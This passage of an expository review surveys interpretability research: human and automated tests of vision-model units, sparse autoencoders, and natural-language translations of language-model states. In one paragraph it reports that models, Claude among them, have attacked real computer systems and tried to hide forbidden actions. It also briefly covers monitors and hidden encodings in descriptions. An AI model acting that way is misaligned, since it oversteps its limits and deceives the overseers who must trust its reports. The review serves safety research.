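These results rule out a large benefit from scale within the range tested, but not a small one, because the researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of 10 percentage points or more. The largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and vision models with billions of parameters already existed. Training data varied more, by a factor of 400. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were easier to understand than those in early layers, but this pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on less data. More data may therefore have changed which layers people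 could understand without changing the average.

### Less extreme test images

An accuracy of 80% sounds encouraging, but the test images were close to the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with test images from less extreme parts of the range. The references stayed the same. With about 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet training set, the strongly activating test image had roughly the following rank:

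| Difficulty | Source of the strongly activating image | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

Accuracy with exemplars fell sharply at the 99th percentile and declined further at the 95th and 85th. With feature visualisations, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th. Nearly every unit became harder to predict, and units that had been easy at first did not reliably stay easy. The step to the 99th percentile moves the test image from about 200th place to about 13,000th, though Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as only a slight increase in difficulty.

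This test would be unfair if a unit behaved one way at the very top of its activation range and another way below it, because the reference images would then illustrate one behaviour and the test images the other. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly towards the strongest activations.

That argument has two weaknesses. The 15 plotted units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder tests used two versions of ResNet-50. A single peak can also hide two kinds of content. If two equally large groups of images have normally distributed activations with the same spread, the combined distribution has one peak whenever their means are within two standard deviations of each other. In ResNet-50, for example, neuron 136 responds to dog-like animals at lower activations and snow at high ones, so the subject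 can change even when activation changes smoothly.

The harder test is still a fair way to judge exemplars as an explanation, since an explanation should hold for all of a unit's activations. It is a less fair way to judge whether people can understand the unit, because participants never saw how it behaves at the activation level they had to predict, and the two test images differed less in activation. Even someone who understood the unit well would therefore make more mistakes. Showing reference images from the same part of the activation range as the test images would help to distinguish a poor explanation from a unit that people can't understand.

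### Answering by elimination

The two-choice experiment has another weakness, which also affects the easy version. If the least activating references show corn and one of the test images shows corn, participants can tell that the other image is the answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer from the 2023 study.

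In 2023, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gained 23 points and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order. But ViT-B/32 also had more room to gain because its baseline was lower. Both models achieved about 0.57 of their possible gain (23/40 and 26.4/46.4). The control therefore shows that a three-point difference in raw accuracy doesn't tell us which model is easier to understand, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier.

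### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two new tasks so that participants could not answer by elimination. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

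The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final internal state of each model. They then took 559 ImageNet photographs, one for each of 559 broad categories, and selected the three sparse features that mattered most for classifying each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, almost 5,900 in total. For each feature, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine exemplars and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. They then did one of two tasks:

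- *Pointing.* They clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active.
- *Describing.* They wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers found the share $p$ of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the clicked spot. They compared it with $p_\mu$, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

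$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average value lies at the 80th percentile and someone clicks a spot at the 90th, the score is 0.75. A spot of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But a random click scores $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the average value written as a fraction. That is 0.5 when $p_\mu$ is 0.5 and 0.35 when it is 0.8. Features confined to a small area usually have a high $p_\mu$, so random clicks on them score lower.

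The descriptions received two scores. *Plausibility* measures how well a description matches close-up crops from the exemplars, as judged by CLIP, and the expected score for unrelated pairs is 0.19. *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
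|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Pointing, other heatmaps (%) | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet it came last on pointing and agreement, which makes it another example of explanations seeming better than they are.

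The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The second row scores the same clicks against heatmaps made by a different method, which shrinks ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4. People may also have succeeded on some trials by guessing the main object, without using the explanation. The researchers had selected features that were important for classifying particular photographs, and such features are often active on the main object. If people clicked on those same photographs, as the number of trials suggests, that guess would often have been right. Testing a group that saw no explanations would measure how often such guesses succeed.

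The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features were. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did better on pointing (rank correlation 0.91) and plausibility (0.99). Chance can't explain this, since random clicks score lower on concentrated features. Colin and colleagues cite DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, as a sign that a capable model can also be fairly easy to understand.

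### Agreement and conflict with 2023

Both studies found that more capable models are not easier to understand, but their results conflict on how much models differ. In the 2023 study, the differences were mostly insignificant, including those between the CLIP models and their ordinary versions. In the 2026 study, CLIP scored clearly lower than ViT-B. This is more puzzling because Colin and colleagues studied only the final state in 2026, and training on more data had seemed to help in later layers in the 2023 results. The cause of the conflict is hard to identify because the 2023 study used single units from many layers, the 2026 study used sparse features from one layer, and the tasks were different.

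The 2026 study also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because five of its six models are about equally large. The sixth, ViT-S, is smaller. ViT-B beat it by 5.7 points on pointing, had higher agreement and tied with it on plausibility. This is only one pair, and ViT-B's autoencoder had twice as many features, but it is a reason not to assume the 2023 result always holds.

Colin and colleagues tested too few models to support their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. Across their six models, the correlations between ImageNet accuracy and three measures of interpretability were between −0.48 and −0.60. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate trade-off would have gone undetected.

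### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing hundreds of models would settle such questions, but testing just nine in the 2023 experiment cost about $12,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the two-choice test using DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people. A unit's *machine interpretability score* is calculated from the following quantities.

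Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating references and $E^-$ the nine least activating ones. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two test images, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between an image and a set of references. For each test image, the program computes how much closer it is to the strongly activating references:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

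The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)/0.16}}$$

and the score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The paper prints the last step as multiplication by 0.16. With cosine similarities, that could never give more than 0.66, so the reported scores of up to 0.99 imply division.

Suppose the terrier has a similarity of 0.50 to the shaggy dogs and 0.30 to the least activating references, while the beach has 0.35 and 0.40. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.20, $\Delta_-$ is −0.05, and $p$ is 0.83.

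Zimmermann and colleagues validated the score in two ways. They first compared it with the human results from 2023. They had used only 5% of those units to set the constant 0.16. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. Because about 30 people had judged each unit, chance variation in their answers limited the single-unit correlation to about 0.82.

To test the score's predictions, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 among those nobody had tested, and recruited 236 people to take the two-choice test on them. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring units. The correlation between human and machine results was 0.85.

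This is good evidence that the program predicts how people perform on the test, but it does not make the test itself any better. The program can answer by elimination, as people do. If both test images in the terrier example had a similarity of 0.35 to the strongly activating references, those references would be uninformative, but the program could still use the least activating ones, and $p$ would be 0.65.

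### What the score showed across 835 models

The program takes less than an hour per model on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues ran it on more than 70 million units from 835 models. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.54. This is similar to the correlations Colin and colleagues found but could not distinguish from zero, and it makes a moderate trade-off more plausible than no relationship. But accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation in scores between models.

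The best units had similar scores in all models, at around 0.95. The models differed mainly in how many low-scoring units they had. Some models had a distinct group of units with scores just above 0.5, which people would hardly be able to predict.

Units in relatively wide layers scored higher than those in narrow ones. This fits the idea that extra width reduces superposition, but wide layers also tend to be in particular places in a network, which could explain the difference. Widening some of a model's layers might therefore help people understand it, even though enlarging the whole model may not.

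Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the model became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The score was already above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units responded to colour. As with automated scores for language models, a high score doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

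Zimmermann and colleagues warn that training models to raise the score could produce models that score well but remain hard for people to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four other automatic measures, including how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, and compares three of them with human judgements.

### Recognising a feature without naming it

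Participants in the two-choice experiments never had to say what a unit responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They consider a sparse feature interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if no one can describe the difference.

An *intruder task* tests whether people can predict what a feature responds to. A person sees five short excerpts. Four activate the feature and have the activating words marked, while the fifth activates only other features and has random words marked. The person has to identify the excerpt that doesn't activate the feature, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

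The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time, which suggests that they recognised the intruder in 55% of trials and guessed in the rest. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. It correlated at 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same features, but at only 0.52 with a small Llama model's. Two people who work on sparse features may not be typical, but Borowski and colleagues found that experts did no better than others on images.

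The task also avoids the main unfairness of the harder image test, because all four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. People therefore see how the feature behaves at the level being tested. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weak ones, but it stayed well above chance at every level. For the features that were easiest overall, it was above 75% even at the weakest level, so people can recognise content in these features' weak activations when they see suitable examples.

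A feature can respond to different content at different activation strengths. In another version of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. When four were among the strongest activations and one among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. If most features represented a single thing that is either present or absent, it should have done no better than chance, which is 20%.

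One of Paulo and Belrose's examples shows what the proposal gains and what it misses. The four activating excerpts are "2000 kg of steel were", "10 tons of wheat in", "2 g of sand" and "10 days since", and the intruder is "The dog was walking in". Anyone can find the intruder, whether they think of the others as measurements, quantities or something they can't put into words. The excerpts may even be more informative than the label "units of measurement", because they suggest that a number has to come before the unit. The label would also fit a sentence about how scientists define the kilogram.

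But a person who wrongly believes that the feature responds to any number would find the intruder just as easily. If one in ten intruders contained a number, that person would have to guess only in those trials and would be right about 92% of the time. Random intruders seldom reveal that a person's idea is too broad, a weakness the task shares with top-and-random sampling. Intruders such as "2000 people" or "page 10" would test whether the person had understood the role of the unit.

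People could also pick out the intruder from the marked words alone, without reading the sentences. The marks in the four activating excerpts fall on related words, such as "kg" and "tons", while those in the intruder may fall on an unrelated word such as "was". Chen's checks on marked tokens would be worth repeating here.

If features were often hard to put into words, many would do well on the intruder task but badly on tests of their written explanations. The evidence is mixed. People's accuracy on the intruder task had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Written explanations may therefore be adequate for recognising which tokens in a sentence activate a feature, but less so for recognising which sentences do.

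People who can recognize what a feature responds to but can't describe it have to look at examples of every feature they want to understand, and can only give colleagues those same examples. To find all the features about measurement among a million, they would still need labels to search.

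## Whether a different unit is easier to explain

A common response to the poor results for neurons is that researchers have been explaining the wrong units. The argument for sparse features runs as follows:

1. Neurons are hard to explain because each one mixes several features.
2. A sparse autoencoder separates those features and gives each its own unit.
3. So a short label for a sparse feature should hold on all the inputs that activate it, including those that activate it weakly.

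The conclusion also requires that people have words for the separated features and that the features belong to the network, not just to one autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

In the basic design, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out alongside two variants, the encoder computes the activations $z$ from the internal state $x$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

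$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one sparse feature, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activations, so $\lambda$ sets the price of using features.

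Suppose a network stores three features in two units: cats along the direction (0.6, 0.8), cars along (0.6, −0.8) and snow along (−1, 0). A cat at strength 2 produces the state (1.2, 1.6), and a car at strength 2 produces (1.2, −1.6). The first unit has activation 1.2 on both, so its best short label is "cats and cars". Suppose an SAE uses the three directions in both its encoder and decoder, with no biases. For the cat, the dot products of the state with the three directions are 2, −0.56 and −1.2. ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (1.2, 1.6) exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2. Using the two original units as features would also rebuild the state, but the loss would be 0.28.

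The separation is less clean when features occur together. A cat in snow, with both features at strength 1, produces (−0.4, 0.8), for which the encoder outputs 0.4 for cats and 0.4 for snow. These are the right features, but at less than half their true strength. The penalty also lowers activations. For a feature of strength $s$ that occurs alone, the loss is lowest at an activation of $s - \lambda/2$, which here is 0.05 too low, so features weaker than 0.05 disappear.

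The SAE training objective does not refer to meaning. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that SAE training favors many more directions than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few active features at a time. They argue that these conditions are at most necessary. A dictionary could meet all three and still contain features that nobody can name.

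### Anthropic's early evidence

The first strong evidence for the argument came from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of the researchers rated 162 neurons and sparse features without knowing which were which, using examples from across the activation range. The ratings went up to 14 and covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and how consistently it fitted the examples and the words that the unit promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, while the median sparse feature scored 12. The difference was very large, but it came from one rater and a tiny model.

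In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. For a few features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, another Claude model rated how well the label fitted texts at different activation levels. The label almost always fitted the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but texts that activated it weakly were often only loosely related to the label. The third step of the argument was therefore only partly true, even for features Anthropic had chosen as good examples.

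### Sparse features in vision models

Olson and colleagues compared sparse features with the original dimensions of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They noted which ImageNet classes activated each unit, found the smallest WordNet category containing all of those classes, and calculated the unit's coverage, which is the share of the category's classes that activated it. For example, a unit that activated on three out of four kinds of whale and nothing else would have a coverage of 0.75 for "whales".

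| Units | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 61,440 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| Sparse features | 491,520 | 479 |

Sparse features did far better than the alternatives, but only one in a thousand matched a category almost exactly. The measure is strict, since one stray class can ruin the coverage of an otherwise coherent feature, and many things people have names for are not WordNet categories. The comparison also favors sparse features somewhat, because the original dimensions are units of the running state, and feed-forward neurons would have been a harder test.

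Chiaburu and colleagues adapted OpenAI's simulation score to images. They trained SAEs on an image model's states for small patches of each photograph. They also divided each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model then used these captions in place of tokens to explain each feature and predict its activations.

They tested three SAE designs on nine combinations of image model and dataset. The vanilla design uses the penalty above, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, and matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones did not. The last column averages the nine results.

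| Design | Share of features active | Variance reconstructed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 93% to 99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90% to 99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89% to 99% | 0.35 |

All 27 SAEs reconstructed the internal state well, but none had an average score above 0.44. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor predictor of whether people can understand the features. Other common measures were no better. For example, the simulation score did not correlate with a score for how similar a feature's activating images are.

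Chiaburu and colleagues did not score any neurons, so the low scores don't show that sparse features are worse than neurons. In the vanilla SAEs, half of the features were active at once, so these SAEs hardly test the claim that sparsity separates features. The only really sparse design had the highest average score, but TopK scored lower than vanilla despite being sparser. The captions may also explain some of the low scores, because the language model can't name the spots on a bird's wing if the caption leaves them out.

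The score depends on the captions, since shuffling them lowered it from 0.35 to −0.01 in one test. There is weaker evidence that it reflects human judgement. In a survey covering two features, its correlation with people's results was 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Half of the test photographs are top-activating and half are random, so the score, like others that use this sampling method, penalises broad explanations too lightly.

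In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by choosing pairs of similar photographs that activated a sparse feature very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, had to predict which photograph activated the feature more, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given a text label, the model was right 59% to 63% of the time on photographs of birds and cars, and 71% to 74% on ImageNet. Given example images that activated the feature strongly and weakly instead of a label, it was right 68% to 73% of the time on birds and cars.

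Labels did worst where the categories were most alike. Gu and colleagues show two features that activate on nearly the same parts of the same birds, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is. To tell such features apart, they strengthened or weakened each one and used a decoder to turn the altered state back into an image. Adding these images to the strongly and weakly activating examples raised accuracy on birds and cars by another one to two percentage points. So a sparse feature can represent a single property even when its examples don't show which property it is.

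### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one mainly for the letters and one mainly for the digits. Splitting doesn't necessarily make labels less accurate, and the narrower features may be easier to describe, but it does leave more labels to read.

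*Feature absorption* does damage labels. A general feature stops activating on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates on them instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a poodle produces a state with strength 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, "dog" and "poodle". Reconstructing that state with both features takes a total activation of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "poodle" feature that includes what poodles share with other dogs, and a "dog" feature that does not activate on poodles.

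Suppose a general dog feature does not activate on poodles, and 20 out of 100 dogs are poodles. The label "dogs" then has perfect recall for the feature but a precision of only 0.8. "Dogs except poodles" would be exact, but few people would think of it, because all the feature's exemplars show dogs. Showing an explainer weaker activations would not help either, because poodles produce no activation at all. To find such gaps, researchers have to test inputs that fit the label.

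In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared sparse features with 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of object that people had already labelled in photographs. For each property, they found the single feature with the highest F1 score. They then built small groups of features, where each new feature had to cover images that the earlier ones had missed. They counted a group as detecting the property in an image if any of its features was active.

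Groups of up to three features consistently matched the properties better than single features did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five features, and a few needed over ten. But the groups of up to three still did much worse than a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, which contained information that the SAEs only partly isolated as separate features.

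The grouping method can reassemble "dogs" from "poodles" and "other dogs" because it accepts either feature. It can't build "striped belly", Klotz and colleagues' example of splitting, from "stripes" and "belly", because that property requires both at once. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be features that together describe an image well.

A second test used pairs of images that differed in one property, such as when an image-editing model changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted or removed an umbrella from a street scene. If the features matched to "spotted" were active on 20% of images before the edit and 60% after it, and those matched to "solid" fell from 70% to 40%, the score would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. This test can expose features that respond to something associated with the property instead of the property itself. The feature that best matched "sports ball" responded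 to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball.

Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. They recommend moderate sizes, although in one design trained on DINOv2 the largest dictionaries scored highest on edited images. The bird dataset is small, and in two designs larger dictionaries reconstructed new bird photographs less well, a sign of overfitting. Some of the decline may therefore come from having too few photographs rather than from dictionary size itself.

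### Features from another training run

If sparse features are part of the network, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them again. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some of the GPT-2 features they studied did not recur. Even when a feature's direction recurs, the feature may not be the same, since two features can share a direction and still activate on different inputs.

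Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a stricter test on two image models. Li paired each feature with its closest match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, then removed each one separately from the model's internal state and recorded how the output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each setting.

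| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

When Li matched features with those of an SAE whose directions stayed random, none of the pairs passed, so the other passes were not luck. But only 8% of the sampled features at layer 6 of DINOv2 had a passing match in all four other SAEs, compared with 58% in the smaller dictionary at layer 11.

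Feature splitting does not explain most of the failures. If one SAE had split another's feature into several, those features together should reproduce the original's effect. Li tested this with weighted sums of all the features in the second SAE, and at most 65 more pairs passed in any setting. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 photographs, so larger training sets might give more stable features.

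A label can be accurate even if its feature never recurs in another SAE, because the feature still activates on a definite set of inputs. Such a label correctly describes one SAE but doesn't identify a part that the network itself uses. In the last two rows of the table, doubling the dictionary size lowered the share of passing pairs from 70% to 41%, which suggests that adding features has a drawback.

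### What counts as all the features

A network has a fixed number of neurons, so explaining all of them is a clearly defined task, but researchers choose the number of sparse features. In 2023 Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to more than 131,000 features on the same 512 neurons, and none of these sizes was the correct one.

Feature splitting makes the percentage of features with good labels hard to interpret. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features and researchers find good labels for 600. A larger dictionary splits each of the 600 into ten variants that are just as easy to label, and leaves the other 400 unchanged. The share with good labels rises from 60% to 94% (6,000 of 6,400), but researchers understand the network hardly any better.

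Even a very large dictionary can lack features for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. Concepts that are rare in the training text may need far larger dictionaries to get their own features.

A more meaningful measure would be how much of the network's internal state, or of its performance, the labelled features account for. This measure does not rise just because features split. It also takes into account the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which has no labels. In Li's SAEs that part was between 4.5% and 10.5% of the variance. But a high score on this measure could still leave people with too much to read. At layer 6 of DINOv2, an average of 552 features were active on each image patch, so a full account of one patch would take about that many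 labels.

### The case for returning to neurons

The first step of the argument is also disputed. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the unit for cat faces and car fronts famous, but he now thinks that he and others misread such examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in the network's design, not superposition, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. He says almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

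Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, SAEs solve a problem that better-designed networks don't have, and researchers can go back to units whose number is fixed by the network. The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with results for ResNet-50, where even the best single-concept explanations in the last block had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. Both could be true if "easily interpretable" means that a person quickly sees a pattern, which is a lower standard than predicting activations over a whole dataset.

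Goodfire has made a similar argument about language models. According to a summary by the forum user testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that explanations could ignore most weak activations, since removing them has little effect on the model's average performance, though it could still have large effects on rare inputs. The summary also reports that most neurons have a single role and that automatically written explanations predict their activations.

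### Translating a whole internal state into text

Neurons and sparse features both divide the internal state into parts that need labels. Another approach skips the parts and describes the whole state at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models for this at Anthropic. A *verbaliser* turns a state into a few paragraphs of text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into a state. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the state. Training works as follows:

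1. Cut texts off at random points and record the model's internal state at the last token.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. Train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the state, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the summary.
3. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each new state, and measure how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the state from each one.
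4. Adjust the verbaliser to make the more successful descriptions more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

For a state $h$, its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the average state $\bar{h}$, the measure of success is the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first two steps and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

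A good reconstruction does not guarantee a truthful description, because the verbaliser's choice of words could encode information that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

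The reconstructor could also succeed with a description that doesn't explain how the model processed the input. It starts as a copy of the model's own layers, so it might rebuild the state very well from a description that only repeated the input word for word. Experiments that edit the descriptions are better evidence. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, about a man grabbing a carrot, and the description of its state mentioned a rabbit, a word that had not yet appeared. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed a state from both the original and the edited version, and added the difference to the model's own state. The second line changed accordingly in about half of the attempts.

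In another experiment, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions implied a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model answer with odd numbers much more often. The edit did not name any answer, so it can't have worked simply by making a particular word more likely.

Descriptions also led the researchers to a fault they could check in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

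Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the text did not mention. Statements were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true statement tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a single statement was true. Training did not reduce the rate of false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this rate only for statements about the input, because statements about the model's internal reasoning have no known answer to check against.

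### What a translation gives up

Unlike a label, a translation applies to one token of one text and makes no prediction about other inputs, so it has no precision or recall across a dataset. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 states, each with its own description of several paragraphs. Researchers have to know which text to look at, because they can't search a list of everything the model represents for dangerous items, as they might with labelled features.

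Translation avoids the problems of splitting, absorption and dictionary size. It can also express a thought that combines several concepts, such as a plan to end a line with "rabbit", instead of spreading it over many labels.

Other methods use one fixed rule for all inputs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies the same linear map to every state at a given layer and lists the concepts represented there as tokens. The list can't show how the concepts relate to one another, and it describes only one state at a time.

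Anthropic has moved its research in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team previously aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading it. Another is that models, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Such an investigation concerns particular texts, so it can proceed without labels that hold for all inputs.

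These reasons are mostly about urgency and don't show that a complete explanation is impossible. But Lindsey also reports that a complete explanation has proven difficult, while translating internal states into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic already bases monitors for its models on translation tools, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

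## How networks and people see differently

A sparse autoencoder may separate the features that a neuron mixes, but it can't supply words for them. Some visual features may have no short description that people would understand. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Human words follow human perception. People name the differences that they notice and need to talk about.
2. Networks use cues that people don't notice, or group images in ways that people don't.
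3. So some accurate explanations will not be understandable, and some understandable ones will not be accurate.

The word "short" matters because nobody could remember thousands of long descriptions, even if English can express each one. For example, a unit might respond to stripes of a certain width at a certain angle, but only next to something green. The argument leaves open how many features it applies to, which depends on how far the second premise holds.

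### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by shape, which may be why they easily understand line drawings and cave paintings. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks do the same, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

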